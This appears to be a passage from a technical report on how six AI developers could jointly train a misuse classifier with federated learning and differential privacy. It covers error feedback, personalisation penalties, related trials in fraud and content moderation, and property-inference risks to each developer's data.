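These results are for the lowest noise setting tested. With 16 times as much noise per step, the budget allowed slightly more rounds, but accuracy never exceeded 20%.

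*First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2025) addresses clipping directly with a technique called error feedback. Each participant stores an estimate of its update and sends a shortened version of the difference between the real update and the estimate. The participant and the server then each add part of this shortened difference to what they have stored. The sixth developer in the earlier example could therefore send its full push of 10 in parts over several rounds. The paper's proof sets no limit on how much participants' data may differ.

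The noise also accumulates in the server's memory, so the speed of these corrections matters. Shulgin and colleagues trained an image classifier for 300 rounds with noise set for an epsilon of 8. It reached about 70% accuracy with slow corrections but only 55% to 60% with corrections ten times as fast. When a random quarter of the participants took part in each round, the model reached 65% accuracy after about 1,200 transmissions, compared with almost 4,500 when everyone took part. Six developers that all need to contribute in every round would not get this benefit.

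Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework*, report that a fixed C and Gaussian noise can make training on uneven data swing back and forth. Their server adjusts C based on earlier updates, which improved stability and accuracy on three image datasets. Developers using this idea should calculate C only from noisy updates, because the updates' exact lengths would leak information about their data.

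### Separate models that learn from each other

The developers don't have to agree on a single model. *PLayer-FL* (2025) notes that organisations often have enough data to train an adequate model alone, so federated learning is only worth joining if it produces a better one. Liu and colleagues found that, on data from road sensors, models that organisations trained alone beat a shared model when there was no privacy noise, because the organisations' data differed. With noise, the shared model could be better, because averaging cancelled some of the noise. Adapting the shared model to each organisation afterwards often didn't help, because it added new noise that was not averaged out.

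They recommend a compromise in which each organisation trains its own model but pays a penalty for moving away from the average of all the models:

penalty = (λ / 2) × (distance from the average)²

If λ (lambda) is zero, each developer trains alone. A higher λ makes their models more similar. The penalty uses only models that are already private, so it doesn't add to the privacy loss.

A simple case shows when this helps. Suppose each of six developers wants to estimate one number, such as the best cut-off score for flagging a conversation on its own platform. Let τ² be the variance of the true numbers across developers, and v the variance of the error in each developer's own estimate, including privacy noise. From the formulas in Liu and colleagues, the best λ is v/τ², and the average squared errors are:

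| v, when τ² = 1 | Own estimate | Average of all six | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

Stronger privacy raises v, so developers should rely more on each other as they add noise. The mixture helps most when training alone and sharing one model work equally well.

In experiments on four datasets, including pupils' exam results and movements recorded by smart glasses, the compromise consistently beat other ways of adapting models to each organisation. It also did at least as well as training alone or sharing one model, except under the strictest privacy settings. Some competing methods did worse partly because they needed extra passes over the data, which used up privacy budget.

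These comparisons leave out the privacy loss from finding the best λ. Trying ten values on the same reports can multiply epsilon by ten. Choosing the number of trials at random reduces this loss, but in some of the simulations by Liu and colleagues the remaining loss still outweighed the benefit. The six developers might do better to choose a rough λ from public data and keep it.

### Trials on fraud and abuse

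No AI developers appear to have published a trial of jointly training a misuse or safety classifier with differential privacy. The closest test between separate companies comes from banking, where the payments network Swift (2025) worked with 13 banks on a fraud detector and tested it on ten million artificial transactions. The joint model was twice as effective at finding known fraud as models trained on a single bank's data. In Google Cloud's description of the design, each bank starts with Swift's existing anomaly detector and trains it on its own data, and the banks' updates are combined by secure aggregation. Neither account gives an epsilon, and Swift was still planning a second phase with real transactions.

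The other trials simulated their participants or involved much smaller organisations:

- *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (2025) trained a detector for malicious prompts across three simulated participants with uneven data. It performed almost exactly as well as one trained on all the data together. But the test had only 102 prompts and both models got nearly all of them right, so it could hardly have revealed any harm from uneven data. The protection came from keeping the prompts local.
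- *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) let independently run social media servers train moderation models with similar servers. Detection of harmful posts improved by about 13% over models that each server trained alone. Choosing similar partners avoids some of the problems of uneven data, but the companion-chat developer might find no partner among the other five.
- *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (2022) combined federated learning with differential privacy to detect harmful tweets. With ten participants instead of fifty, the classifier still scored about 81% on a scale where 50% means guessing. Its participants were users' devices, not companies.

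Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who had worked on federated learning between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance. Very few were explicitly concerned that uneven data would harm the model, while more objected that participants with little data would benefit unfairly from those with a lot. All their projects relied on legal contracts, and some interviewees considered differential privacy unnecessary for their purposes.

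One interviewee said that testing different epsilon values and clipping settings would give the organisation the most confidence. Such tests would use up privacy budget if the developers ran them on real reports and shared the results. Kuo and colleagues also found that clients often want a federated model to match one trained on pooled data, even where the law forbids pooling. Six developers who expected this would be under pressure to reduce the noise.

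### What an update reveals about a developer

As with the weekly counts, protecting single reports doesn't hide a developer's overall mix of misuse. An update can reveal that mix. Suppose the classifier starts by giving each of the 20 categories a 5% chance for every conversation. Its last layer has one parameter per category that raises or lowers the category's score. In the first round, the average gradient for that parameter is 5% minus the category's share of the developer's reports. If 70% of the reports concern malware, the gradient is −0.65, and anyone who sees it can work out the 70%.

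If C is 1 and there are 10,000 reports, the noise from the last row of the earlier table has a standard deviation of about 0.007 on this parameter, so an observer could estimate the malware share to within about 1.5 percentage points from a single round. Clipping would shrink the gradient somewhat, but an observer who knows C can largely correct for this.

Researchers call this kind of attack property inference. *FRIDA* (2024) describes two existing attacks that estimate the mix of categories in a participant's data from the last layer's gradients, the previous round's model and the number of examples. It uses them to detect free riders, participants that contribute no real data. *Whispers of Data* (2025) trains its attack on simulated participants with different levels of noise, which makes the attack less sensitive to differential privacy.

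Other attacks can reveal properties of the training data that the classifier was never meant to learn. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) describes one in which the attacker computes many updates from data with and without a property, then trains a second classifier to distinguish them. A competitor might use this to find out whether a developer's reports come mostly from business customers. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) adds that regular updates reflect changes in a participant's data, so an attacker can try to detect when a property first appears. This could reveal the week in which one of the six developers discovers a new campaign.

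Secure aggregation would hide the separate updates, but a developer could still subtract its own from the total, as it could with counts. Adding enough noise to hide a developer's whole contribution would protect against this but ruin the model. A partial remedy that would do less damage to the model is for every developer to train on the same number of reports from each category, so that its update no longer reflects how common each category is in its data. This works only for categories in which all six developers have enough reports, and a developer with none in a category would still stand out.
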